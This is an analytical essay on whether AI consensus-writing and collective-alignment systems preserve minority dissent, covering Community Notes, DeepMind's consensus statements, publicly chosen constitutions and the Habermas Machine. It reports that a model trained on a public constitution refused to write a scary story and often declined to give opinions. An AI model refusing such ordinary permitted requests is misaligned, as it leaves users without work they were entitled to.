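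BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* (2022) quotes a post of 21 December 2022 in which the Community Notes team said that the September requirement had applied only to new contributors, and that the team was now extending it to everyone because average note quality had risen so much. Alimohammadi and colleagues treat established contributors as the group that experienced the policy change, and read their shift between October and January as a response to it. But for most of that time, those contributors could write notes without earning any Rating Impact. They may have cared about the score anyway, or expected the rule to reach them. Newcomers had to earn points from the first day, so if they conformed, they may have done so from their first rating and shown no change afterwards. The contrast between the two groups is therefore weak evidence that the rule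 caused the shift.

The staggered dates could provide a better test. If the requirement produces conformity, established contributors who were short of five points should have changed how they rated after 21 December much more than those who already qualified. Researchers could also compare newcomers' ratings just before and after they reach five points. Contributors who have been voting strategically have less reason to continue once they can write notes, so their ratings should drift back towards their own views, while the ratings of those who have become more moderate should stay about the same.

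Chuai and colleagues hint at how raters behave without the reward. Once X displays a note, a contributor can no longer earn points by agreeing with that verdict, and raters who usually oppose the note's author then become more hostile. They may have been holding back before. But the people who rate a note after it appears are not necessarily those who rated it earlier, and some may have come to object.

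*Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026) took another approach, comparing votes with the reasons given for them in an online community whose members vote in sequence and can see earlier votes. It found that deference was concentrated among peripheral members. Short comments are hard to interpret because they reflect politeness and habit as well as judgment. The reasons given in Community Notes are even less informative, since raters tick them from a list.

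A direct experiment would be more convincing. X could tell a random half of its raters that certain ratings will not affect their score, keep those ratings private, and compare the two halves on the same notes. If minority raters gave the same answers either way, conformity to the score would be unlikely to explain the shift. If they disagreed more when their score was unaffected, the difference would measure how much the public ratings understate dissent.

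### What a reward model would learn

Until somebody runs such a test, the amount of dissent missing from the ratings is unknown. The same uncertainty applies to any language model trained on them, whatever its objective, because a reward model can't learn from the ratings that people would have given in private.

Suppose minority raters privately value a majority-friendly note at 0.1 but expect a verdict of 0.8. With *w* at 0.4, they report 0.52, and a reward model trained on their ratings will predict roughly 0.52 for similar notes. A training objective that used the lowest approval in any group, which ought to protect this minority, would treat the note as tolerable to everyone. Giving the minority's ratings three times the weight would not help, because those ratings would still be 0.52. The developer could not correct the ratings by calculation either, since some raters who report 0.52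 honestly think the note is worth about that much.

If minority raters instead avoid notes about a war, the reward model has to infer their opinion of such notes from their ratings of other notes, perhaps about scams. It may predict that they would approve of a text they would have rejected, or fail to predict their approval of one they would have welcomed.

The usual check on a reward model would not reveal either problem. Developers train the model on some of the ratings and test how well it predicts the rest. If the same raters skewed their answers toward agreement in both sets, a model that reproduces that skew will score well. To detect the error, developers would need some ratings from people who had nothing to gain by agreeing.

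## Training models on what groups agree about

Bakker and colleagues, who worked at Google's AI company DeepMind, paid participants about £15 an hour whatever they thought of the model's statements. Because participants earned no points for agreeing with anyone, their ratings are probably closer to their private opinions than ratings on Community Notes are. They also wrote down their opinions before the model tried to combine them, so readers can check what happened to a dissenter's argument.

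### From opinions to a statement

Bakker and colleagues wrote 152 questions about British policy and had Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, generate 3,500 more in the same style. They checked these by hand and kept 2,922. They discarded questions likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views, so the results concern disputes over things like food taxes and may not carry over to more bitter ones.

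The 3,211 participants were in groups of four or five. In each round, group members had five minutes to write their opinions on one question. They also rated a one-line proposal, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads", on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The language model received the question and the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.

A reward model then used each participant's written opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each candidate statement, which meant 80 predictions for a group of five. The researchers had trained the model on comparisons drawn from earlier participants' ratings. If a participant rated one statement at least two points above another, the model learned to score the first one higher for a person with that participant's opinion.

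Finally, a social welfare function combined the five predictions for each candidate into one group score. The participants saw the candidate with the highest score and rated how much they agreed with it and how well written it was.

### One score for the group

Bakker and colleagues used a family of welfare functions that economists call isoelastic:

*W = [(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))*

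Each *u* is one person's predicted agreement, and *n* is the number of people. *α* controls how much weight the formula gives to those who like the statement least. When *α* is 0, the formula is the plain average, known as the utilitarian function. As *α* grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest score in the group. This version is called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for the arrangement that is best for whoever is worst off. When *α* is 1, the formula would require dividing by zero, so the geometric mean replaces it. That version ranks statements by the product of people's scores, much as Polis multiplies groups' approval rates.

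Suppose five people would rate two statements as follows:

| Ratings | Average (α = 0) | Geometric mean (α = 1) | Lowest (α → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 2 | 5.2 | 4.82 | 2 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 4.8 | 4.78 | 4 |

The first statement has the higher average, but the second has the higher minimum score. The first also has a slightly higher geometric mean, even though one person in five dislikes it. The second statement overtakes it once *α* passes about 1.08. If the objector rated the first statement 1 instead of 2, its geometric mean would drop to 4.19, below the second statement's.

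Ranking by the lowest score protects each individual, whereas Polis and Remesh protect only the groups they recognise.

### How people rated the statements

In the main evaluation, the system selected the statements with the highest predicted average rating. Participants preferred these to statements from the original Chinchilla, guided only by a prompt, more than 70 per cent of the time. The selected statements also did better when compared by the rating of each group's least satisfied member, so choosing by the average did not please the majority by leaving dissenters worse off.

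About half the rounds were divisive, meaning that at least one person disagreed with the others about the one-line proposal. In 40.8 per cent of these, the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. The rate was 33.8 per cent for the original Chinchilla, which had no training for the task, and 31.9 per cent for the fine-tuned model without the selection step. Much of the agreement therefore came from using a capable model to write a joint statement, and selection by predicted approval added several percentage points.

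A unanimous rating shows that a dissenter accepted the statement, but not why. The statement may have included the dissenter's case or left out whatever the group was arguing about, or the dissenter may have changed their mind. Participants rated the original proposal only before they saw the statements, so these ratings can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the statements depended on what participants had written. Without telling anyone, they sometimes withheld one or two of the five opinions from the model. People whose opinions were withheld agreed with the resulting statements 0.47 points less, on the seven-point scale, than people whose opinions the model had received. Both groups gave similar ratings for writing quality. The model was evidently using the opinions rather than just producing something that anybody would like.

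The 0.47 is an average over everyone whose opinion was left out, many of whom would have been in the majority. A majority member loses little by being left out, because the model still receives similar opinions from other people, but a lone dissenter might lose much more. Bakker and colleagues do not report a separate figure for dissenters, although it would directly measure how much a minority's opinion affects the text.

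### Why the welfare function made no difference

In a further experiment, the researchers selected statements by the average, the geometric mean and the lowest of the predicted scores, and asked participants to rate all three selections. None of the three methods showed its expected advantage, including selection by lowest score, which should have worked best for the least satisfied person. Only one of the nine comparisons differed clearly from chance. In that comparison, the least satisfied person did better with the statement chosen by the average than with the one chosen by the lowest score, the opposite of what was expected. With nine comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

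Bakker and colleagues suggest that selecting by the average already raises the lowest rating, so the other functions can add little. This explanation fits the main evaluation. The 16 candidates may also have been too similar, because no formula can select a candidate that includes the minority's case if none of them do.

A third possible explanation is how the researchers trained the reward model. It learned only from comparisons between statements that the same person had rated, so nothing in its training fixed one person's scores relative to another's. Suppose it predicts scores of 5 and 2 for a majority member on two statements, and 1 and 3 for an objector. The lowest scores are 1 and 2, so the Rawlsian function picks the second statement. If the reward model added five points to both of the objector's scores, it would fit every training comparison equally well. But the lowest scores would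 now be 5 and 2, and the Rawlsian function would pick the first statement. Averaging the two people's scores picks the first statement in both cases. The reward model's scores may have been roughly comparable between people anyway, but the training did not ensure it.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a related limit. In some standard models of preference, a single comparison from each person isn't enough to determine which of two answers an egalitarian function should prefer. Asking each person to choose the best of three answers can be enough, under certain assumptions. Bakker and colleagues had participants rate six statements on a numerical scale, which provides more information than comparisons. Training directly on those ratings would have kept some information about how satisfied each person was, although people use such scales differently.

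The null result means only that switching to a more egalitarian formula did not detectably help dissenters in this system. The choice of formula could still matter in other settings, and dissenters may have done poorly under all three. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies the egalitarian aim while the model is still writing. Its search procedures look for wording that suits the least satisfied participant, using scenarios from the Habermas Machine, the successor to the 2022 system. That could help if the finished drafts are too similar. But the measure of success was perplexity, or how improbable a text is under a language model, and people may not like the wording it favours.

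### What happened to three objections

In the speed-limit round, the objector gave five reasons for lower limits, but the joint statement mentions only pollution and fuel use. It treats both as matters for public education about "the effects of driving too fast". That phrase suggests that drivers are at fault, whereas the objector was criticising speeds that the law allows.

The tyre particles, the deaths and the point about journey times, which answered an obvious objection to lower limits, are missing from the statement, though its mention of stricter enforcement near schools presumably relates to safety. The statement also begins with "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate", so a reader would assume that all three participants were satisfied, including the one who had answered "Yes" to the question.

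Like the objector, another participant wanted change, in this case lower limits in some built-up areas, and the third approved of the reduced limits around schools and parks. A proposal to lower the limit on some busy streets might have satisfied all three. The statement could therefore have included some of what it left out without losing agreement, and the model may just have summarised the opinions badly.

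The statement dilutes the objection, but one example does not establish a pattern. Bakker and colleagues do not report how participants rated the statement, so the objector may even have been content with it.

They do print ratings for a round about banning smoking in the home. Three participants opposed a ban, mostly because the home is private or nobody could enforce it. The third participant wanted smoking banned everywhere, to improve people's health and relieve pressure on health services. The table shows their answers converted to the seven-point scale, on which 4 is neutral.

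| Statement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 (wanted a ban) | Person 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban in the home (fine-tuned model, best of 16) | 5 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Ban where children are present (fine-tuned model, no selection) | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Ban in the home (original model, given examples) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3.5 |

The winning statement includes none of the third person's argument about health services. It would have beaten the other two under every welfare function in the isoelastic family, however egalitarian, because its ratings, ordered from lowest to highest, are higher than theirs at every rank. The dissenter needed a statement that included the reasons on both sides.

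In the remaining example, four of the five participants broadly favoured government subsidies for house prices. The fifth argued that prices settle on their own and that subsidies would weaken the incentive to work and save. The winning statement repeats one supporter's opinion almost word for word and omits the opponent's argument. It does restrict subsidies to people in work, but two of the supporters had asked for that.

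None of the three winning statements mentions that anyone disagreed. The scoring may not be the cause, because the fine-tuning prompt said that a citizens' jury "came to the following consensus view", and a report of continuing disagreement would be an odd way to finish that sentence. Researchers could separate the two causes by checking all 16 candidates in many rounds for the dissenter's position and reasons. If the rejected candidates include these more often than the winners do, selection is removing dissent. If they are equally rare in both, the prompt or the model's own tendencies are a more likely explanation.

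Bakker and colleagues foresaw some of the danger. They warned that someone might present a consensus statement as unanimous and so misrepresent the minority.

### Choosing a model's rules by vote

A rule for training a chatbot can affect everyone who uses it, not just one small group as a misleading joint statement does. Huang and colleagues used Polis to select such rules in 2023. Their 1,002 American participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, but the researchers admitted only people who had already read about and discussed generative AI.

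Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, cut the statements to 275 before the scoring. They removed duplicates and nonsense, but also statements they considered hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible. Huang and colleagues acknowledged when they announced the project that some of these decisions were matters of judgment.

Polis found two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid participants. For a statement to pass, the product of the two groups' approval rates had to reach about 0.723, which 85 per cent approval in each group would achieve. Even if everyone in the larger group approved, a statement would fail if about 28 per cent of the smaller group, roughly a tenth of all participants, withheld approval. If the same number of people withheld approval but were spread across both groups in proportion to their size, approval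 would be 90 per cent in each group, and the statement would pass with a product of 0.81.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is fair for scattered dissenters but understates the smaller group's power. Fewer than half of the 275 statements passed. Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, like the one Anthropic had written for its model Claude, and it had no special democratic justification. A longer constitution would have included more contested statements.

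The researchers wrote 21 example statements for participants and tagged eight as potentially controversial. Only one of the eight, a rule against endorsing conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart in the final constitution. The missing rules include those on free speech, marginalised communities, historical injustice, non-Western perspectives and support for democracy, and two opposing rules on individual liberty and the common good. At least ten of the other 13 examples appear in the constitution in some form.

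The two opposing rules failed because the groups didn't agree on them, but some of the other controversial rules may have just been unpopular. The researchers also list rejected statements that had little support overall, including one against training AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

A model without a rule on free speech can still discuss it, because leaving out a rule doesn't forbid what the rule recommends. Participants also approved rules that could help minorities, including the rule about reflecting all sides of a situation and one favouring the response that "most acknowledges more than one correct answer". Groups can therefore agree that an AI should report disagreement.

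### How the publicly chosen rules changed the model

Huang and colleagues trained one small model on the public constitution and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's. The two models did equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't include enough information to answer it. The difference was especially large for disability, possibly because the public had asked for accessibility. This is good for some social minorities, but the test does not measure whether a model presents minority opinions.

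OpinionQA comes closer to that. It compares a model's answers to survey questions with the answers of different groups of Americans. Both models resembled liberals slightly more than conservatives, and the public constitution did not measurably change that balance. But the public model resembled every political group less, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to answer, usually explaining that it preferred not to give subjective opinions.

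A model that declines to take sides treats majority and minority alike, and it could still explain both positions to a user who asks. OpinionQA can't show whether it does, because it only collects the model's answers to survey questions. Huang and colleagues did not directly test whether the public model followed its rule about reflecting all sides. They also trained both models on the same set of questions, and later said this was probably a mistake, since some of the public's rules may have had little to do with those questions.

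The researchers published a few answers to questions designed to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model answered that it had no view. The public model also refused to write a very scary story about death, apparently because participants had approved a rule favouring the response that is "least scary". Participants voting on that rule in the abstract might not have expected it to apply to a request for a horror story.

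The experiment can't isolate the effect of cross-group endorsement either, because it compared rules chosen by the public with rules written by a company. To find out what the Polis score contributed, researchers would need a third model, trained on whichever of the same 275 statements had the highest overall approval. That model might not have differed much from the one trained on the public's rules, because participants mostly agreed. The median statement divided them about as much as a seven-to-one split would.

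### Public input in 2025 and 2026

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) later helped smaller communities write constitutions using the same Polis score. CIP's *Community Models* describes three such communities: Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian influencers, and people returning to society after long prison sentences. The former prisoners wanted a model that would put contacting a lawyer before contacting a parole officer, because what they told officials could be used against them. CIP thinks outside experts would probably have missed this need, and a national vote might have too. A group that is a small minority in its country can set the rules for its own model, but the same scoring rule still applies to dissenters within the group.

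These constitutions guided the model as it drafted, checked and revised its answers, so they did not require further training. The participants used their models very little. CIP concluded that individuals can already get what they want from a personal chatbot by asking for it, and that collective rules would be more useful for systems people can't control individually, such as AI tutors across a school district. Outvoted users would also find those systems the hardest to leave for an alternative.

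OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a different exercise, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of contentious requests. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found about 80 per cent agreement. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

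Average agreement of 80 per cent could mean that everyone occasionally disagreed with the Model Spec, or that a minority consistently did. These cases would need different remedies, but OpenAI focused on preferences participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. After internal review, it adopted some changes to the Model Spec as a result. It also raised the possibility of several sets of defaults for people with different values.

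Some of that disagreement is visible in data from the same participants. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria by which participants judged answers to 986 requests. The full version contains about 15 criteria per request, including some that contradict each other. A shorter "core" version keeps up to four compatible criteria with high average ratings. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes one criterion that the answer should give relevant Islamic context and another that it should avoid religious commentary unless the user wants it. The core version includes neither criterion.

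The core version uses average ratings, so it protects smaller groups less than Polis does. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants. However, the dominant view is sometimes that an answer should include dissent. For example, participants on average favoured an answer that gives arguments for and against the claim that a universal basic income would help the US economy, and the core version keeps the request for both.

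In a follow-up study, the full version and the core version, which drops the conflicting criteria, agreed about which of two answers was better around 90 per cent of the time. They also predicted the crowd's overall ranking about equally well. But a measure of how well the scores match the crowd would hardly register a loss that mattered only to a few people. Hitzig and colleagues recommend the data mainly for diagnosis and research, and warn against treating a high score as a goal in itself.

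Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have put its rules to a public vote. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in public feedback of this kind. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) mentions asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. That is far more people than Huang and colleagues reached, but the users were not voting on principles. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) describes helping to write Claude's constitution as an Anthropic employee. None of these later exercises involved fine-tuning a model on rules that had to win approval in every opinion group, so the small model from 2023 remains the most direct evidence of what such rules do.

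## Minority views in the Habermas Machine's statements

Participants in the 2022 experiments who disliked the joint statement could only give it a low rating. In its successor, the Habermas Machine, participants can write what is wrong with the statement, and the machine then revises it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described this system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024) and reported tests with 5,734 people in the UK. They also estimated how much weight the minority's position had in the statements, a figure the 2022 paper lacks.

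In a typical session, about five people each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether voting should be compulsory. A language model drafted candidate statements from these opinions, and a reward model predicted how each participant would rank them. Participants then ranked the four best candidates and wrote private critiques of the winner. The machine used the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to draft revised versions, which participants also ranked. Finally, they chose between the original winner and the top-ranked revision. Each question took about 15 minutes, and participants never communicated directly with each other.

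### An election among drafts

Bakker and colleagues had averaged the levels of agreement that their reward model predicted. The new system turns each person's predicted scores into a ranking of the drafts, then simulates an election using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares drafts two at a time. One draft beats another if more people rank it higher, and a draft that beats all the others wins. If the results form a cycle, so that no draft beats all the others, a further rule picks the winner.

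Rankings avoid a weakness of the earlier system, whose reward model had no common scale for different people's scores. In the essay *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, several of the machine's developers give another reason to prefer rankings (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). If strength of preference counts, people can gain an advantage by exaggerating how much they like or dislike a draft.

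But strength of preference can also protect a minority. In this hypothetical group of five, people would rate three drafts on a seven-point scale as follows:

| Draft | Each of three majority members | Each of two minority members | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's case | 7 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Compromise | 6 | 5 | 5.6 |
| Minority's case | 1 | 7 | 3.4 |

The compromise has the highest average and the highest minimum, but the Schulze method picks the majority's case because three of the five people rank it above each of the others. Those three would have been nearly as happy with the compromise, but that doesn't affect the result. Any draft that more than half the group ranks first will win.

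The simulated election therefore doesn't test for cross-group endorsement, even though the developers describe the machine as a way to find common ground. Dissenters can still affect the result if majority members disagree about which draft is best, or if the majority prefers a draft that makes some concessions. The developers say organisers could use a different counting rule that gives minorities more influence. They also acknowledge that they did nothing to diversify the drafts beyond preventing exact duplicates, which limits what any counting rule can achieve.

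Rankings also don't reflect how much each person has at stake. If a group is discussing fines for people who don't vote, the ranking of a participant who could not afford the fine counts the same as that of a participant who always votes. The developers' worry about exaggeration applies here too, because giving more weight to people with more at stake would give everyone a reason to overstate their stake. Giving minorities more influence would not solve the problem either, because the people with the most to lose may be in the majority.

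### Where the figures 0.29 and 0.36 come from

Tessler and colleagues estimated the minority's influence with text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. For each question, the researchers used the difference between the embeddings of two opposite answers, such as "Voting should be compulsory" and "Voting should not be compulsory", to define a line. Every opinion or group statement has a position on that line. The researchers split each group into a majority and a minority by how much participants had said they agreed with the proposal. They then estimated how much each side's position on the line contributed to the position of the group's statement.

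A simplified calculation shows what such a weight means. Say the majority's opinions have an average position of 0.8 on the line and the minority's have an average of −0.6. If the minority's weight is *w*, the statement's position is

*(1 − w) × 0.8 + w × (−0.6)*

With a weight of 0.29, the statement is at 0.39. With a weight of 0.36, it is at 0.30, slightly closer to the minority.

In the experiments, minorities made up 29 per cent of a group on average. Their position had an average weight of 0.29 in the first statements, almost exactly their share, and 0.36 in the revised statements. Selecting drafts for predicted approval therefore did not favour the majority beyond its share of the group, and the critique round gave the minority more than its share. Tessler and colleagues did not build in any rule favouring minorities at that stage. The minority's weight probably rose because people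 who were content with the first statement had little to criticise, so most of the requests for changes came from dissenters.

This is the most encouraging result so far for the hope that a consensus-writing system can preserve dissent. But it measures only stance, and a statement can move towards the minority's position without representing the minority's views any better. In the example above, a statement too vague to take any position would be at 0, which gives a minority weight of 0.57. That is almost twice the minority's share, although the statement contains nothing that any dissenter wrote. A revised statement with a few more qualifications than the original would also move towards the middle. Participants rated the machine's statements as more informative than those of human mediators, so the statements can't have been empty. But the rise from 0.29 to 0.36 is small enough that extra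 hedging could account for some of it.

The measure also ignores anything that doesn't lie along the line, such as the reasons people give for their positions. In the speed-limit discussion from 2022, the objector mentioned deaths, pollution and tyre particles. Adding the sentence "some roads may need lower limits" would move a joint statement towards that person's position without restoring any of those reasons. Two people who want lower limits, one because of deaths and the other because of noise, might have the same position on the line, and a statement could represent both by this measure without mentioning either concern.

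The intensity of a view can disappear in the same way. Someone who thinks compulsory voting violates their conscience may write in more extreme terms than someone who thinks it is a nuisance, and so get a more extreme position on the line. But averaging that position with four others produces a moderate number, which can't show whether readers of the statement would learn that someone objected on grounds of conscience.

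*Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, calls the embedding analysis "pretty ad hoc" but says that some way of demonstrating neutrality is important. The developers also call the measure imperfect. They point out that common ground is often a new idea, which no weighted average of the original opinions would capture.

### Human readers and one dissenter

Human readers can notice missing reasons that an embedding measure would not detect. Tessler and colleagues asked outside judges how well the statements included the minority's view. The judges saw no significant difference between the machine's statements and those of human mediators, although participants preferred the machine's about 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were untrained members of the public, each chosen at random from a group of six to write its statement. A professional mediator might have included more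 of the minority's case than the machine or the untrained mediators did.

The LessWrong explainer reproduces a session on compulsory voting from the article's supplementary materials, in which participants chose among statements from several versions of the system. The first winning statement, from the full Habermas Machine, acknowledged possible benefits of compulsory voting but mainly opposed it. It also proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways to raise turnout, which none of the participants had suggested. Four of the five participants ended up agreeing that the government should not fine people who don't vote, while the fifth still dissented.

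A dissenter whose only concern was low turnout might have welcomed the new proposal, but it would have offered little to one who thought voting was a duty. The critique round did not settle the matter, because the revised statements changed only minor details and the dissenter had stopped taking part by then, for reasons the explainer could not determine. A revision can only respond to the critiques that people write, so if the most dissatisfied participants are also the most likely to leave, the critique round will fail the people who need it most. A single session can't show whether that is common.

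Participants may also dislike having a machine reword their objections. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested an AI agent in group discussions between senior and junior members. Juniors could send private messages to the agent, which posted paraphrased versions to the group. The agent mixed in its own counterarguments to obscure where each point came from.

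The juniors wrote more, but they felt less safe speaking up, less influential and less satisfied overall. In interviews, seniors often discounted what the agent posted, and juniors felt that their points no longer belonged to them. Juniors were more satisfied and less marginalised when the agent posted only its own counterarguments. The Habermas Machine's groups had no such hierarchy, so these results may not carry over, but they show that getting more of a minority's words into a discussion can leave the minority feeling worse.

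### Who changed their minds

Tessler and colleagues asked participants for their position on the question before and after the process. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, but it did not rise when people only read each other's opinions, without a mediator's statement. According to the LessWrong explainer, statements by human mediators raised agreement by about as much as the machine's. Receiving and discussing a joint statement therefore seems to change people's minds, whether or not an AI wrote it.

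The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent, so dissenters sometimes won people over. But these figures understate how much more likely a dissenter was to switch sides than a majority member, because a minority has fewer members who could switch. With the average split, a group of five has about 1.5 people in the minority and 3.5 in the majority. If one person changed sides in each of these rounds, and nobody started out undecided, a minority member was roughly three times as likely to switch as a majority member.

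That imbalance could reflect pressure, since people who find they are outnumbered may go along with the majority. Minority members could equally have been persuaded by arguments, because they read a statement that mostly expressed the other side's position and so probably met more unfamiliar arguments than majority members did.

Participants who read each other's opinions saw everybody's reasons but did not move closer together, so seeing opposing reasons is not enough to bring people together. But a well-organised statement may make those reasons more persuasive than five hurried paragraphs do. Unlike the separate opinions, many of the statements also use the form "We believe", which implies that the group has reached a view. To separate these two effects, researchers could show everyone the same text but describe it to half of them as the group's winning statement and to the others as a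 computer's draft that nobody has voted on. If only the first half changed their views, the apparent agreement would be the cause.

Some evidence suggests that participants were not pressured to conform. They wrote and voted in private, so nobody could hold a dissenting vote against them. In surveys afterwards, they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view and frequently said they had learned about the issue and about other people's opinions. An analysis also found no link between bias in the statements and changes in participants' beliefs. These results make heavy-handed steering unlikely, but they are less informative about mild conformity, since people can defer to an apparent consensus without feeling pushed.

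Tessler and colleagues repeated the study as a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the UK population. On some questions, separate groups shifted in the same direction. This may be because certain arguments persuaded people in every group. But pressure from each group's majority would also produce a common shift on a question where most of the country leans one way, because most groups will have had the same majority. Groups in which the national minority happened to outnumber the other side can help separate the two explanations. Pressure alone should move these groups away from the national majority's view, so if their members still moved towards it, persuasion would be the better explanation.

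### Persuasion without conversation

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that participants cannot have changed their minds through an exchange of arguments, because they wrote opinions and ranked texts alone. He attributes the changes to the machine, which he says imposed a potential agreement based on predictions of what people would find acceptable.

The criticism overstates what happened, since participants did write down reasons and some of these appeared in the statements. But it is right that the process differs from a discussion. When people meet, a dissenter can answer a bad objection or ask the others to explain themselves, and they hear her reasons whether or not anyone writes them into a report. In the Habermas Machine, her reasons reach the others only if they appear in a draft that is selected. When the statement dilutes her view, the other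 participants therefore also miss reasons they might have found convincing.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept that their process lacks the trust, empathy and reciprocity that people can build face to face. *Computation and Deliberation*, a critic's blog post for CACM, emphasizes these omissions and argues that friction between people is itself valuable to democracy. The developers see an advantage in keeping participants apart, because people who don't have to face each other may be more candid. Both views could be right about different dissenters, since writing in private helps people who fear disapproval but deprives those with an unfamiliar case of the chance to explain it.

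Palomo Hernández also objects that the design does not allow a session to end by finding that people's positions are irreconcilable. The machine returns a winning statement even if some participants still reject it, as in the session on compulsory voting. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar argument by Volpe, who holds that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation. Both critics appeal to Habermas, who did not think public debate must end in agreement.

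The developers argue in their essay that common ground can include a statement of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which could set the agenda for later discussion. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* notes that a different prompt could make the machine highlight disagreement. Such a statement would be much better for a persistent minority, but it would still have to rank first. Majority members might prefer a text that presents their view as the group's, and the published experiments don't compare the two kinds of statement.

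Evidence from other AI conversations suggests that argument may play a smaller part in changing opinions than theorists of deliberation hope. In *Beyond argumentation*, people moderated their political positions after a Socratic dialogue with an AI. Transcripts indicated that they had considered other perspectives more, but that their own arguments had not improved. The people who moderated most tended to have little confidence in their initial views, to be susceptible to cues from political elites and to have little contact with the other party. Only some of the effects remained a month later. Considering another perspective is a legitimate reason to change one's mind. But if hesitant dissenters are the most likely to change theirs, a process like the Habermas Machine's could leave only the most confident members of a minority, who may not have the best reasons for their views.

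Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx propose judging this kind of influence by comparing it with the effect of Deliberative Polls. The organisers of these polls give a representative sample of people balanced information, have them discuss an issue in moderated groups, and measure their opinions before and afterwards. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six language models, then compared the changes in opinion with those from four earlier Deliberative Polls. This comparison could also show whether the Habermas Machine moves opinions in the same direction as discussion does, but not whether individual dissenters changed their minds for good reasons, because people in a moderated discussion can also conform.

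### Whether participants trusted the machine too much

Participants rated the machine's statements as less biased than the human mediators'. MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a May 2025 letter to *Science* in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued that people may see the system as objective because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the model. They called for research into how such perceptions affect the outcome.

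The Schulze method, which ranks the machine's statements, can choose one that two people in five strongly reject. A participant who hears that the machine looks for common ground could easily assume that it avoids such statements. If she dissents, she might think the winning statement fairly reflects what everyone can accept, and give up a position she would have kept if she had known that three people were enough to choose it.

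It isn't clear that people generally think of AI as neutral. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* found that people who were told they were talking to an AI judged it less neutral than people who were told they were talking to a human judged their partner. Within the AI group, however, those who believed more strongly in the objectivity of machines saw the AI as more neutral (a correlation of 0.51) and changed their beliefs more (0.33). Cohen and Kugelberg's concern may therefore apply to some participants much more than others. These were one-to-one conversations about health conspiracies, and people may place a different kind of trust in a mediator that summarises their own group's views.

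Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the opacity of language models can undermine the legitimacy of their output. Among other remedies, they suggest showing participants the rankings the reward model predicted for them, so that they can correct mistakes. This would be particularly useful to people with unusual views, whom a model trained on other people's rankings may misread. Participants who misunderstand how the system counts the rankings would still need a plain explanation of the voting rule.

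Outsiders have had little chance to check these findings with new participants. The team released its questions and data, but Palomo Hernández noted in 2025 that the machine was not publicly available and that only its designers had run experiments with it. The team also ran the citizens' assembly replication itself.

### Summaries of hundreds of opinions

The experiments used groups of about five, so even a lone dissenter supplied about a fifth of the text. The developers hope to involve thousands of people but warn that optimising for endorsement at that scale might produce short, bland statements. They suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters.

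This plan could preserve a minority's weight while losing its reasons. If a tenth of the residents object to a proposal and each table has one objector, a proportional statement from each table gives the objection a weight of 0.1. The next stage receives ten similar statements, each tilted slightly towards the objectors, and no statement from the objectors themselves. The final text could still give the objection a weight of exactly 0.1, but any reason that the table statements left out is lost, because the later stages work only from those statements. If the objectors all sat together at ten tables instead, their full case would reach the second stage. The developers point out that people could inspect the statements at every level, so they could at least find out where a reason disappeared.

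Tests with large numbers of opinions suggest that ordinary language models already have difficulty with unusual views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared 18 models, using opinions from Americans on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. The researchers first had 4,500 other people write an opinion on one of the questions and rate how well a summary represented it. They used these ratings to train a small model to score how well any summary represents any opinion.

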